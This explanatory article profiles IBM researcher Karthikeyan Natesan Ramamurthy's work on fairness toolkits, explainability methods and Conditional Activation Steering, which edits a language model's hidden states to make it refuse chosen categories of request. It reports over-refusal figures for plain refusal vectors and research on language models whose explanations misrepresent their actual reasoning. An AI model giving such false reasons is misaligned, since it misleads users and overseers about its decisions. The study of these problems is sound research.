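# Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy on trustworthy AI toolkits and steering the refusals of language models

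## Who is Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, and how does his work measure and reduce unfair decisions?

Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy is an IBM research scientist who studies how to find and correct faults in machine-learning models, such as biased loan decisions and chatbots that refuse the wrong requests. He co-developed the open-source toolkits AI Fairness 360, AI Explainability 360 (for explaining models' decisions) and AI Steerability 360 (for controlling language models). He also co-wrote the 2024 paper on Conditional Activation Steering, a technique that makes a language model refuse some categories of request but still answer others.

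According to his curriculum vitae, Ramamurthy took his first degree at Bharathiar University in India in 2004 and worked for two years at HCL Technologies in Chennai. He then moved to Arizona State University, where his doctorate (2013) dealt with sparse models for images, which describe a picture as a combination of a few elements from a large stock. He joined IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State in March 2013 and became a Principal Research Scientist there in May 2022. Some of his early IBM papers cover subjects other than ethics, such as predicting which employees are likely to leave and estimating the traits of sorghum plants from aerial images. His fairness papers start in 2017, and a speaker biography from O'Reilly (2019) mentions his interest in "the societal implications of machine learning". Few statements by him alone are on record, so his views are known mainly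 from papers he wrote with teams.

### What counts as unfair

Most of his fairness work concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each case to a class. Suppose a bank uses one to approve or refuse loans, and it approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Sex is the protected attribute here, a trait on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Group fairness means that some statistic is equal across the groups defined by a protected attribute, and the simplest is the approval rate. The statistical parity difference is the women's rate minus the men's, here −0.30, and it is 0 when the rates match. The disparate impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, here 0.5, and it should be 1. A common threshold for the ratio is 0.8, based on the "80% rule" in US guidelines on employee selection from 1979, and this bank falls well below it.

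Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions. A woman with the same income and credit history as an approved man should get the loan too. If the bank approved 30 of the refused women at random, the ratio would rise to 1 and satisfy group fairness, but she might still be refused.

One might also want to equalize error rates, as well as approval rates. Suppose 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay, and the bank approves exactly those people. It makes no mistakes about either sex, so it scores perfectly on every measure that compares error rates, but its disparate impact ratio is still 0.5.

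A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica objected that the score's error rates differed between Black and white defendants, while its maker, Northpointe, defended it using other measures. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017), a paper with Ramamurthy as third author, cites a proof that the unequal errors were unavoidable, because a given score meant the same risk in both groups and one group had a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Equalizing the error rates on such data requires giving up something else.

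### A toolkit with 71 metrics

Because of this disagreement, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) included 71 metrics in the first release of *AI Fairness 360*, their free Python package. They argued that no single metric suits every context, and that the choice depends on knowledge of the subject and on one's worldview. Some metrics compare approval rates and others compare errors. The equal opportunity difference, for example, is the gap between groups in the true positive rate, which in the bank's case is the share of good borrowers it approves. The average odds difference is the mean of that gap and the gap in false positive rates. Fewer metrics address individual fairness. One of these is "consistency", which compares each person's outcome with the outcomes of the most similar people.

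The package also had nine algorithms for bias mitigation, which intervene at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model is trained, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. The choice depends largely on what the user can access. A company that buys a model and cannot see inside it can use only post-processing.

Reweighing, a pre-processing algorithm, gives each training record a weight that depends on its group and its outcome. In the bank's records, each of the 30 approved women would count 1.5 times and each of the 60 approved men 0.75 times. Each refused woman would count slightly less than once, and each refused man more than once. The weighted approval rate is then 45% for both sexes, so a classifier trained on these records no longer learns that being a man predicts approval. On US census data, where the favorable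 outcome is an income above $50,000, Bellamy and colleagues report that reweighing shrank the statistical parity difference between women and men from −0.2021 to −0.0119 in records held back for testing.

Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier to make accurate predictions while making it hard for a second model, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from them. Reject option classification is applied after training and changes only predictions near the decision boundary, where the classifier is least confident. There it gives the favorable outcome to the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable outcome to the advantaged group.

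Bellamy and colleagues compared the nine algorithms on three public datasets: the census data (45,222 records), German credit records (1,000) and ProPublica's COMPAS data (6,167). They repeated each test on 25 random splits of the data. Reweighing and optimized pre-processing, which Ramamurthy had helped to invent, improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification improved fairness considerably but significantly reduced accuracy, and the team called it "brittle". Two methods that aim at equal error rates had little effect. Fairness scores varied far more between splits than accuracy scores, especially on the small German dataset, so in an audit of a thousand records, a single split could make the same algorithm look good or useless.

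Ramamurthy is twelfth of the paper's 18 authors, but they are listed alphabetically, so his position doesn't indicate his share of the work. TWIML's introduction to an interview with him, *Mitigating Discrimination and Bias with AI Fairness 360*, called him "one of the architects" of the toolkit.

IBM no longer runs AI Fairness 360 alone. LF AI (2020), a foundation that supports open-source AI software, accepted it as an incubation project in September 2020. The project's site, AI Fairness 360, is now under the Linux Foundation and offers a mailing list for technical governance. The release list in piwheels' *aif360* runs from September 2018 to version 0.6.1 in April 2024, which added a bias detector called FACTS, according to SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes*. Upkeep looks slow, since the package host Cloudsmith still listed 0.6.1 as the stable version about two years later.

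### Rewriting the data

Optimized pre-processing treats the repair of a dataset as an optimization problem. Calmon and colleagues published the method at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017 as *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*. Each record has protected attributes D (such as race), other features X (such as age) and an outcome Y. The method looks for a randomized rule that turns X and Y into new values X′ and Y′ and leaves D alone. In the form that the experiments used, the problem is:

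- minimize Δ, the distance between the distribution of (X′, Y′) and the distribution of (X, Y);
- subject to |P(Y′ = y | d₁) / P(Y′ = y | d₂) − 1| ≤ ε, for every pair of groups d₁ and d₂ and both outcomes y;
- and subject to E[δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | d, x, y] ≤ c, for every combination of d, x and y.

Minimizing the objective keeps the new data useful, because a model that learns from them should resemble one that learns from the originals. The limit ε controls discrimination. With ε = 0.1, no group's rate may exceed another's by more than 10%, whereas the bank's rates of 0.60 and 0.30 give a value of 1. The last condition protects individual fairness by capping the expected distortion δ of each kind of record. Without it, a perfect solution would be to replace everyone's record with a random draw from the whole population. The overall distribution would stay the same and all groups would come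 out equal, but an applicant's own history would no longer matter.

The problem is convex under mild conditions on the distance measures, so a standard solver can find the true optimum. The same rule, averaged over the unknown outcome, then transforms new applicants' records before the model scores them.

Someone has to decide what counts as a distortion. For the COMPAS data Calmon and colleagues set a penalty of 10,000 on moving a person by more than one bracket of age or of prior offenses, and the same penalty on changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended". The opposite change cost only 2. In the paper's first version they protected race and sex together, with ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, and the share of people whom the data record as reoffending changed as follows:

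| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The penalties nearly forced the method to narrow the gap between groups by lowering recorded reoffending rates. It changed the recorded outcomes, and sometimes the age brackets, of men who had reoffended according to the data. Whether this corrects a bias or falsifies a fact depends on how much one trusts the original records, and the mathematics cannot settle that question. Calmon and colleagues wrote that they made no comment on the societal considerations.

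For the conference version they trained two standard kinds of classifier on the transformed data. On COMPAS, deleting race reduced discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy, but much discrimination remained because the other features correlate with race. Optimized pre-processing brought discrimination close to the chosen ε but lost more accuracy than a rival method, learning fair representations (LFR), which recodes the data to hide the protected attribute. On the census data, LFR at its recommended settings reduced discrimination only slightly, while optimized pre-processing reduced it much further, again with some loss of accuracy. Calmon and colleagues did not claim to outperform LFR, since either method can reach other trade-offs with other settings. They argued that their method lets the user control discrimination directly with one number, ε, and see what happens to individuals.

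In the reviews that NIPS (2017) published with the paper, one reviewer doubted that the method was practical. The abstract describes the loss of accuracy as "small", but the reviewer observed that it was much bigger than the difference between a simple classifier and a sophisticated one. A second reviewer complained about the number of settings to tune. Both pointed out that the limits on discrimination and on distortion conflict, so the problem may have no solution. On the COMPAS data with c = 0.25, the solver found no solution once ε fell to about 0.2. The published paper mentions this problem in one sentence and illustrates it in the supplement.

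Another reviewer noted that the number of records the method needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. The published guarantee does depend on the number of possible records, and Calmon and colleagues advise reducing the number of dimensions when that number is large. This seems to me the most serious practical limit, because their experiments used only two or three non-protected features and a real credit file has many more.

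The guarantee on discrimination holds most simply when the later model has access to the protected attribute. Calmon and colleagues concede that such a model may legally count as disparate treatment, the open use of a protected trait in a decision, but they defend it as the better way to reduce disparate impact.

### Correcting the decisions

A bank that rents its classifier from a vendor can do none of this, because it controls neither the data nor the training. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018) addressed this case in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*. They observed that a post-processing method can reach a target approval ratio by changing almost anyone's decision, because the ratio is only an average. Earlier methods chose people at random or chose the borderline cases. Lohia and colleagues proposed choosing the people whom the classifier seems to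 treat differently because of the protected attribute.

For the bank, the procedure runs like this:

1. Take a validation set of women, score each one with the classifier, then change "female" to "male" in her record and score her again. The rise in her score is her individual bias score. Nobody needs to know who later repaid.
2. Mark the women with the highest bias scores. Set the cutoff so that changing their decisions brings the disparate impact ratio into the range from 0.8 to 1.25.
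3. Train a second, small model, the bias detector, to predict these marks from the other features.
4. When a new woman applies, run the detector on her record. If it flags her, give her the decision that the classifier would have given to a man with the same record.
5. Leave every other decision as it was, including all decisions about men.

Lohia and colleagues give two reasons to use the detector rather than score each applicant twice and compare the results. First, a vendor may charge for every score, and the extra scores add up when there are several protected attributes with many values. Second, the cutoff prevents overcompensation, because the bank changes only as many decisions as the group ratio requires.

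They compared the method with reject option classification and a method that equalizes error rates by random changes, using the same three datasets with two protected attributes each. With logistic regression as the classifier, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on flagged and unflagged people) was above 0.85 on all six tasks. The new method had the lowest individual bias on the German and COMPAS data, and it never made individual bias worse, which the other two methods sometimes did. It improved the disparate impact ratio on every task and stayed closest to the original accuracy. Reject option classification did better on disparate impact in five of the six tasks, so a user who cares only about the group ratio and can accept the loss of accuracy would do better with the older method.

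However, the definition of individual bias only catches a classifier that uses the protected attribute directly. If the bank deletes sex from its data, changing "female" to "male" has no effect, so every bias score is zero and the method flags nobody, even if the classifier has learned to infer sex from occupation. Calmon and colleagues had found this kind of indirect discrimination in the COMPAS data after they deleted race.

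A follow-up, *Priority-based Post-Processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness* (2021), gives priority to the people who face the most unfairness and reports reaching fairness faster and with fewer changed decisions. Ramamurthy himself worked with Dennis Wei and Flavio Calmon on *Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (2019), which applies optimization to a classifier's scores.

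### What happens when people use the tools

An old complaint about fairness toolkits is that they reduce a social problem to a number. Bellamy and colleagues largely accept it. They call fairness a "context-dependent social construct that defies simple definition", and they say that their metrics deal with distributive justice, or who receives which goods, and leave out issues such as compensation for past harm. They supplied many metrics because any single one is narrow, but users have to know how to choose among them. Early mock-ups of the toolkit's web demonstration asked users to pick a dataset, the protected attributes and a metric. Even people familiar with AI found this overwhelming, so the team reduced the first step to choosing one of three datasets.

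Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked industry practitioners to build a model that would direct tutoring to Portuguese school students, and then to check it with the full AI Fairness 360 package or with Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that began at Microsoft. Of the eleven who finished, nine assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven asked whether other features might stand in for those.

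Some participants also changed their problem to suit the toolkits. Of the seven who had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category once they saw that the toolkits support classification better. One respondent to an accompanying survey of 56 practitioners had met the same obstacle at work and found little guidance on using AI Fairness 360 with anything but yes-or-no models. Deng and colleagues report that IBM advises using the toolkit only for allocation or risk assessment with well-defined protected attributes. Most participants copied code straight from the toolkits' toy examples.

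The participants were beginners who had about half an hour to explore two unfamiliar packages, and the researchers recruited them partly through personal contacts, so the study provides little evidence about experienced users. But the time pressure may be realistic. Of the 24 survey respondents who answered the question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work, and only 5 of 31 said their organization had a defined process for such problems. Some participants valued AI Fairness 360 as a place to read about metrics and the research behind them. Deng and colleagues recommend that toolkits build on this with lessons, checklists and warnings about common mistakes, such as assuming that deleting the sensitive column solves the problem.

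## What kinds of explanation do his toolkits and methods give?

A fairness metric can show a bank that its classifier approves too few women, but it can't explain why a particular woman was refused. In August 2019 IBM's researchers released a second toolkit, AI Explainability 360, to help answer questions like that. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argue in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that people want different things from an explanation. A doctor may want to see similar patients with the same diagnosis, while a regulator wants to know how the system behaves as a whole.

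Ramamurthy is not among the paper's 20 authors, who thank him for help with medical spending data. His clearest contribution to the toolkit is TED, one of its eight original methods. He was the seventh author of *TED: Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the method.

### Three answers about one loan

Arya and colleagues sort explanations with a short series of questions, and each answer narrows the choice of method:

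- Should the explanation stay fixed, or should the user be able to ask for more? The toolkit offers only fixed ("static") explanations.
- Does the user want to understand the data or the model?
- If the model, does the user care about one decision (a local explanation) or about its behavior in general (a global one)?
- Can people read the model directly, as they can read a short list of rules? If not, they need a model that produces its own reasons, or a "post-hoc" method that explains a finished model from outside.
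- What form should a post-hoc explanation take? A local one can point to features, such as income, or to similar past cases. A global one can be a visualization or a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the complicated one.

The toolkit's online demonstration uses home-equity loan data from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. In it, a data scientist has to check the whole model before the bank relies on it, so the toolkit gives her a model made of weighted rules that she can read one by one.

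The Contrastive Explanations Method finds the smallest set of feature values that would be enough to produce the same decision, and the smallest additions or increases that would change it. A refused bank customer wants to know what would have changed the result, and the method might show that a longer credit history would have been enough.

For the loan officer, who makes the final decision, a method called ProtoDash picks out past customers who resemble the applicant. For an applicant called Robert, it finds James, Danielle and Franklin, all of whom defaulted, and the officer in the story decides to refuse Robert for now. But Danielle and Franklin are weak precedents. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity to Robert is 0.114 and 0.108, compared with 0.690 for James.

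### Scoring an explanation

The toolkit has two scores for explanations that rank features by importance. To measure faithfulness, the user replaces one feature at a time with a "base value" standing for no information, and records how confident the classifier remains in its original answer. The score is −ρ(θ, p), where θ lists the claimed importances, p lists the confidence left after each replacement, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose an explanation gives debt, income and age the importances 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and replacing each in turn leaves the classifier's confidence at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Confidence falls most for debt, which has the highest claimed importance, and least for age, which has the lowest, so the score is close to 1.

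The other score, monotonicity, starts from a record with every feature at its base value and restores the helpful features one by one, from least to most important. The classifier's confidence should rise at every step if the features contribute independently.

Arya and colleagues call both scores proxies and say that evaluation by people is the usual gold standard. The base value is a weak point because the score may depend heavily on what the user enters as blank. A black pixel can reasonably represent "nothing here" in an image, but an income of zero is very informative about a loan applicant.

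### What the makers reported about its use

Two years after the toolkit's release, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) described its impact in *AI Explainability 360*. By then the toolkit had ten methods and 26,218 downloads. At a semiconductor manufacturer, they used one method to transfer information from an accurate neural network to a small decision tree that engineers could read, and the tree's performance rose by about 13%. The engineers then controlled some of the factors it highlighted more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%, in an industry where a 1% gain can be worth billions of dollars. The paper mentions no comparison group, though, so other changes at the plant may explain part of the increase.

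Experts at another company reviewed explanations of a model's mistakes in sorting customer complaints. They found about 80% of the contrastive explanations reasonable, compared with 40% from an earlier method. This is good evidence that the explanations were persuasive, but it is easier for an explanation to be persuasive than to be right about the model.

A financial institution that wanted to train its data scientists drew up four questions that an explanation should answer, such as which features drove a decision and what small change would reverse it. The toolkit could answer all four, but Arya and colleagues add that the toolkit had inspired some of the questions, so the match is less impressive than it sounds.

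The best outside test was a competition that FICO ran in 2018. Data scientists saw a model's explanations and tried to guess its predictions. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. IBM's entry, a model with two rules, took first place in this evaluation. It predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best models of any kind.

Hind and colleagues print the two rules. Applicants with at least 23 accounts in good standing pass if their external risk score is at least 70 and their revolving debt is at most 63% of their credit limit. Those with fewer such accounts need a score of at least 76, but can owe up to 78%. Robert has 33 such accounts, a score of 78 and debt at 21%, so the prizewinning model would have approved him. James and Danielle also pass, but both defaulted. The rules explain the model clearly, but the model is wrong more than a quarter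 of the time.

### TED: learning the reasons along with the decisions

TED starts from the people who will read the explanation, whereas most explanation methods start from the model. Hind and colleagues compare this approach to training a new loan officer, whose supervisor goes through sample applications and gives both the right decision and the reason for it. Each training case therefore consists of the features X, the decision Y and an explanation E that a person supplies.

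In the simplest version, the developer joins Y and E into a single class. Suppose there are two decisions and three reasons:

| Applicant | Decision | Reason | Joined class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Reliable payer (E1) | Approve-E1 |
| 2 | Refuse | Too much debt (E2) | Refuse-E2 |
| 3 | Refuse | Job too recent (E3) | Refuse-E3 |
| 4 | Refuse | Too much debt (E2) | Refuse-E2 |

TED learns three classes from these records, where an ordinary classifier would learn two. If the model predicts Refuse-E3 for a fifth applicant, the software splits that class into the decision, "refuse", and the explanation, "job too recent". TED works with any classification algorithm because it only joins the labels before training and splits them after prediction.

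Hind and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, they used four rules to choose the best move for each of 4,520 tic-tac-toe positions and to label it as a win, a block, a threat or just an empty square. In the second, they used the two rules from FICO's competition, which gave eight possible reasons for loan decisions on about 10,000 applications.

| Task | Decision accuracy without explanations | Decision accuracy with TED | Explanation accuracy |
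|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Loans | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The extra classes slightly improved the decisions. But the loan results are weak evidence about real lending. The rules agreed with what borrowers actually did only 72% of the time, and Hind and colleagues changed the records that disagreed, so the model was learning two simple rules from data that followed them exactly. They concede that the accuracies may be artificially high.

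*Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019), where Ramamurthy is one of three authors credited with equal contributions, reports a later, harder test. It used photographs of skin lesions with three possible diagnoses, including melanoma. A non-expert had sorted the images into 47 groups of lesions that looked alike, and each image's group served as the explanation. The version that was best at explanations assigned 45% of test images to the right group, which is far better than guessing but still wrong more often than right. The version that was best at diagnosis reached 73% accuracy, against 70% for a model trained on diagnoses alone, but its explanations were right only about 34% of the time.

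They also predicted whether people would find a molecule's smell pleasant, with ratings such as "sour" and "musky" as the explanations. The best version classified 65% of molecules correctly, compared with 52% for the better of two baselines. The test set had only 69 molecules, so the difference is nine molecules. The 65% is also the best result from many settings.

Collecting explanations takes effort, so in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) removed most of them from the training data and had a model fill in the gaps. With 90% of the explanations missing, accuracy fell only slightly for most algorithms. Random forest also stayed near 100% accuracy with more than 30 possible reasons, although two other algorithms became unstable. These explanations again came from rules. Hind, Wei and Zhang left explanations written by people for future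 work, even though the method's main appeal is that it explains decisions in the user's language.

### Whose reasons are they?

Nothing in TED's training ties the reason a model gives to how it reached its decision. If a bank's loan officers used to turn down people from one neighborhood and wrote "too much debt" in the files, a model trained on those files with TED would learn to turn down people from that neighborhood and give the same false reason.

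Hind and colleagues write that TED "does not attempt to probe the reasoning process of a model" and instead seeks to replicate the reasoning of a human expert. They think that probing suits engineers, who can act on the details, and that everyone else needs reasons in familiar terms. Most people would not understand a chemist's 5,000 measurements of a molecule, even if a method ranked them faithfully. Hind and colleagues also cite psychological research finding that people prefer simple, general explanations, even over more likely ones. A bank that uses TED has to write down in advance every reason it will give, so an auditor can read the full list.

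They suggest that people who have to justify each training decision will find the biased ones harder to justify. This seems plausible when the bias is careless, but much less so when people are hiding it on purpose.

They also appeal to guidelines on the EU's data protection law, under which companies should find simple ways to give the rationale for a decision, or "the criteria relied on in reaching the decision", without necessarily explaining the algorithm. The guidelines support simplicity, but TED cannot guarantee that the reasons it gives are criteria the model relied on. When the reasons follow clear rules, high explanation accuracy means that applicants given the reason "too much debt" usually do have too much debt. That may be enough for a loan officer who wants a quick check. TED is the wrong tool for a refused applicant who suspects discrimination, because she needs to know what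 actually drove the decision.

### Measuring the shape of a decision boundary

Ramamurthy's work on topology, the mathematics of pieces and holes, describes the model itself. Its practical aim is to help a company choose among a vendor's finished models when it cannot test them on its own data. Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody (2018), in *Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2019, propose comparing the complexity of a model's decision boundary with the complexity of the data. With two classes, the measurement runs as follows:

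1. Join each data point to nearby points of the opposite class. Points far from the boundary have no such neighbors and drop out.
2. Join two points of the same class if they share a neighbor of the opposite class.
3. Fill in each triangle that these lines form, and do the same for the higher-dimensional equivalents. The result is a "complex", a scaffold that follows the boundary.
4. Count its connected pieces (the Betti number β₀) and its loops (β₁). A boundary that forms a single circle has one of each.
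5. Repeat this with looser and looser definitions of "nearby". Pieces and loops that persist across many scales probably belong to the boundary, and short-lived ones are noise.

Using a single distance to decide which points are nearby works badly when points are dense in some places and sparse in others. Ramamurthy and colleagues therefore join points i and j of opposite classes when the distance between them is at most κ√(ρᵢρⱼ), where ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbor in the opposite class, and κ is the scale they vary. On artificial data with two circular boundaries of different sizes, this locally scaled distance showed both circles at once for κ between about 1 and 1.2, while the fixed distance never did.

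For the main experiment, they used three collections of small images, showing handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. Each collection has ten classes, which gives 45 pairs, and they trained a neural network to tell each pair apart. They measured a model's complexity by using its own predictions as the labels and adding up the pieces and loops over all scales. The data for the digits 0 and 4 has a complexity of 479. A model trained to separate 0 from 9, with complexity 525, classified the 0s and 4s with 96.08% accuracy, while a model trained on 0 and 5, with complexity 1,058, was only 63.41% accurate.

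That example makes the method look better than it is, because a handwritten 4 looks a lot like a 9. Judged by complexity alone, a model that separates 6 from 9 would be a closer match, at 509. The fuller test is more convincing. For each of the 45 datasets in a collection, Ramamurthy and colleagues compared the five models closest in complexity with the five farthest away. On average, the closest models were more accurate in all three collections.

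The benefit came from avoiding models that were too complex. Among models simpler than the data, being closer to the data in complexity made no significant difference for the digits, and for the other two collections the much simpler models did slightly better. These results do not easily fit the 2018 text's conclusion that the measure identifies a level of complexity "below which" a model will suffer. A buyer would do better to use the measure to avoid needlessly complex models.

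The method can also need many labeled points. The theory's guarantee of recovering the boundary's shape with probability 1 − δ requires more than (1/qk)(ln 2N + ln 1/δ) points, calculated for each class, and the larger result applies. N is the number of small balls needed to cover the boundary, q is the share of the data in that class, and k is a lower limit on the chance that a point of that class lands in any given ball. With q = 0.5, k = 0.01, N = 50 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,500 points. A sharply curved boundary needs smaller balls, so N rises, k falls and the required number of points grows quickly. The guarantee also covers an idealized complex that takes too much computation to build, rather than the practical one used in the experiments. *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, including Ramamurthy, 2020) reduces the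 number of labels needed by requesting them only for points that appear to lie near the boundary.

### When the model can explain itself

The difficulty with TED is more acute in language models. A chatbot readily gives reasons for its answers, and it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing what good reasons sound like. Its reasons can therefore sound good even if they had nothing to do with the answer.

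One way around this is to test what the model's answer depends on instead of relying on the model's explanation of itself. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), by Lucas Monteiro Paes, Ramamurthy and nine others, does this for tasks such as summarizing a document or answering questions about it. Their method, MExGen, changes parts of the document, runs the model again and gives each part a score for its influence on the output. It extends two older methods, LIME and SHAP, which explain classifiers in a similar way.

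This is harder for a language model because each run takes a lot of computation, the input is long, and the output is text, so the method needs a way to express a change in the output's wording as a number. Working at several levels helps with the first two problems. In a document of 40 sentences with 25 words each, removing one word at a time would take 1,000 runs. Removing one sentence at a time takes 40, and examining the words of the three most influential sentences takes another 75. The risk is that the method never examines the words of a sentence that seems unimportant by itself. Ramamurthy had worked on explanations at several levels before, and his curriculum vitae lists him as first author of a 2020 NeurIPS paper on them.

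In automated tests and evaluations with people, the team found that MExGen could give more faithful explanations than the alternatives, including explanations generated by the model itself. *ICX360* (2025) describes In-Context Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit that includes the MExGen code. The toolkit deals with the text that a user gives the model. It can show that a summary relied on the third paragraph, but it doesn't cover what the model learned in training.

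The other approach is to question the model further. *Cross-Examiner* (2025), which Ramamurthy co-wrote, starts from evidence that models' explanations can misrepresent their reasoning. The method takes a multiple-choice question, the model's answer and its explanation, and breaks the question and explanation into simple facts of the form subject, predicate, object. For example, "The Sikh person was giving information" becomes ⟨Sikh person, was, giving information⟩. It then looks for patterns in these facts and uses them to write yes-or-no questions, each with the answer the model should give if its explanation reflects its reasoning.

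Suppose a model picks one of two loan applicants and explains that the other recently changed jobs, which makes repayment doubtful. The model might then be asked whether a recent job change makes repayment doubtful for a third person. If it answers no, its explanation was at best incomplete.

An outsider can run this check on a commercial chatbot because it doesn't require access to the model's hidden states, the internal numbers that Conditional Activation Steering reads. But it can only catch a model that contradicts itself, so a model that gives the same false reason every time would pass.

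## How does Conditional Activation Steering make a model refuse some requests and answer others?

Unlike Cross-Examiner, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) needs access to a model's hidden states. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can read and change these states. CAST reads them to detect what a request is about, and changes them to make the model refuse.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, September 2024) introduced Conditional Activation Steering (CAST). Bruce W. Lee, the first author, was then an intern at IBM, and Ramamurthy is third of the seven authors. The paper was a spotlight at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. IBM's toolkit AI Steerability 360 now includes CAST.

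Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) is meant for cases where what a model should refuse depends on the product. A bank may not want its assistant to give medical advice, but a health service needs one that does. Retraining a model for each customer is expensive, and CAST avoids this because it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Adding a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A model uses the last layer's numbers to predict the next token.

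Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Steering changes the hidden state h to h + αv, where v is a vector associated with some behavior and α sets the strength. With h = (3, 4), v = (−1, 2) and α = 2, the new hidden state is (1, 8). If α is too small, nothing noticeable happens, and if it is too large, the model starts to write nonsense.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal vectors generally made models refuse prompts they otherwise accept, with a strong effect in Llama models and a weaker one in Google's Gemma models. But a plain refusal vector affects every prompt. When Lee and colleagues added one to a small version of Qwen 1.5, Alibaba's open model, it refused all the harmful test prompts and 96.4% of the harmless ones. It also refused to name two countries that use the euro.

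### Adding a switch

CAST keeps the refusal vector, which Lee and colleagues call the behavior vector, and adds a condition vector that detects whether a prompt belongs to a given category. Setting it up takes four steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples. For refusal, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a willing answer, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". This gave 10,000 pairs. For harmfulness, they paired 4,050 harmful prompts, covering 45 kinds of harm, with everyday instructions from a public collection called Alpaca.
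2. Run the examples through the model and record the hidden states. At each layer, subtract the midpoint between the two groups and take the first principal component, which is the direction in which the examples vary most. That direction is the vector for the layer.
3. Run a grid search for the condition vector. It tries different layers, thresholds and directions of comparison ("above" or "below"), and keeps the combination that best separates the two groups of prompts. Lee and colleagues chose the behavior vector's layers and strength by hand.
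4. When a user sends a prompt, check the condition once. If it holds, add the behavior vector at the chosen layers for every token of the answer.

In symbols, h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv. The projection proj_c h is the part of h along the condition vector c. The similarity of two vectors a and b is a·b / (|a||b|), and f is 1 if the comparison holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0). The projection of h onto c is (3, 0). Its similarity to h is (3 × 3 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 3) = 9/15 = 0.6, so a condition requiring a similarity above 0.5 is met. A hidden state of (−3, 4) would also score 0.6, because the formula measures how closely h lies along the line through c, regardless of which way h points along that line.

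In practice, the settings vary between models. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model built on Llama 3, the check for harmfulness happens at layer 7 and is triggered when the similarity is *below* 0.048. In Zephyr, it happens at layer 2 and is triggered when the similarity is above 0.558. An operator therefore has to repeat the search for every model, although Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to reproduce.

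The second step can go wrong because the direction in which the examples vary most may reflect something other than harmfulness. If the harmful prompts were much longer, for instance, the vector might partly measure length, a risk Lee and colleagues mention. The grid search gives some protection, since a vector that measured only length would usually separate the groups badly, but it can only test the vector on the available examples.

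### How well it worked in the original tests

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should decline, and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. Refusal rates for four of the models were:

| Model | Prompts | Unsteered | Plain refusal vector | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | Harmful | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% |
| | Harmless | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
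| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| | Harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr | Harmful | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| | Harmless | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Danube 3 | Harmful | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| | Harmless | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |

The switch costs some harmful refusals, about 15 percentage points in Hermes 2 Pro, but it removes nearly all the false ones.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran the same prompts through two models that Meta had trained for safety. Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones, and Llama 2 13B refused 88.4% and 3.0%. Their conclusion that CAST matches or exceeds safety-trained models is too generous, because its harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench prompts and so were similar to the test prompts. Meta may also have used a different list of harms, as they acknowledge.

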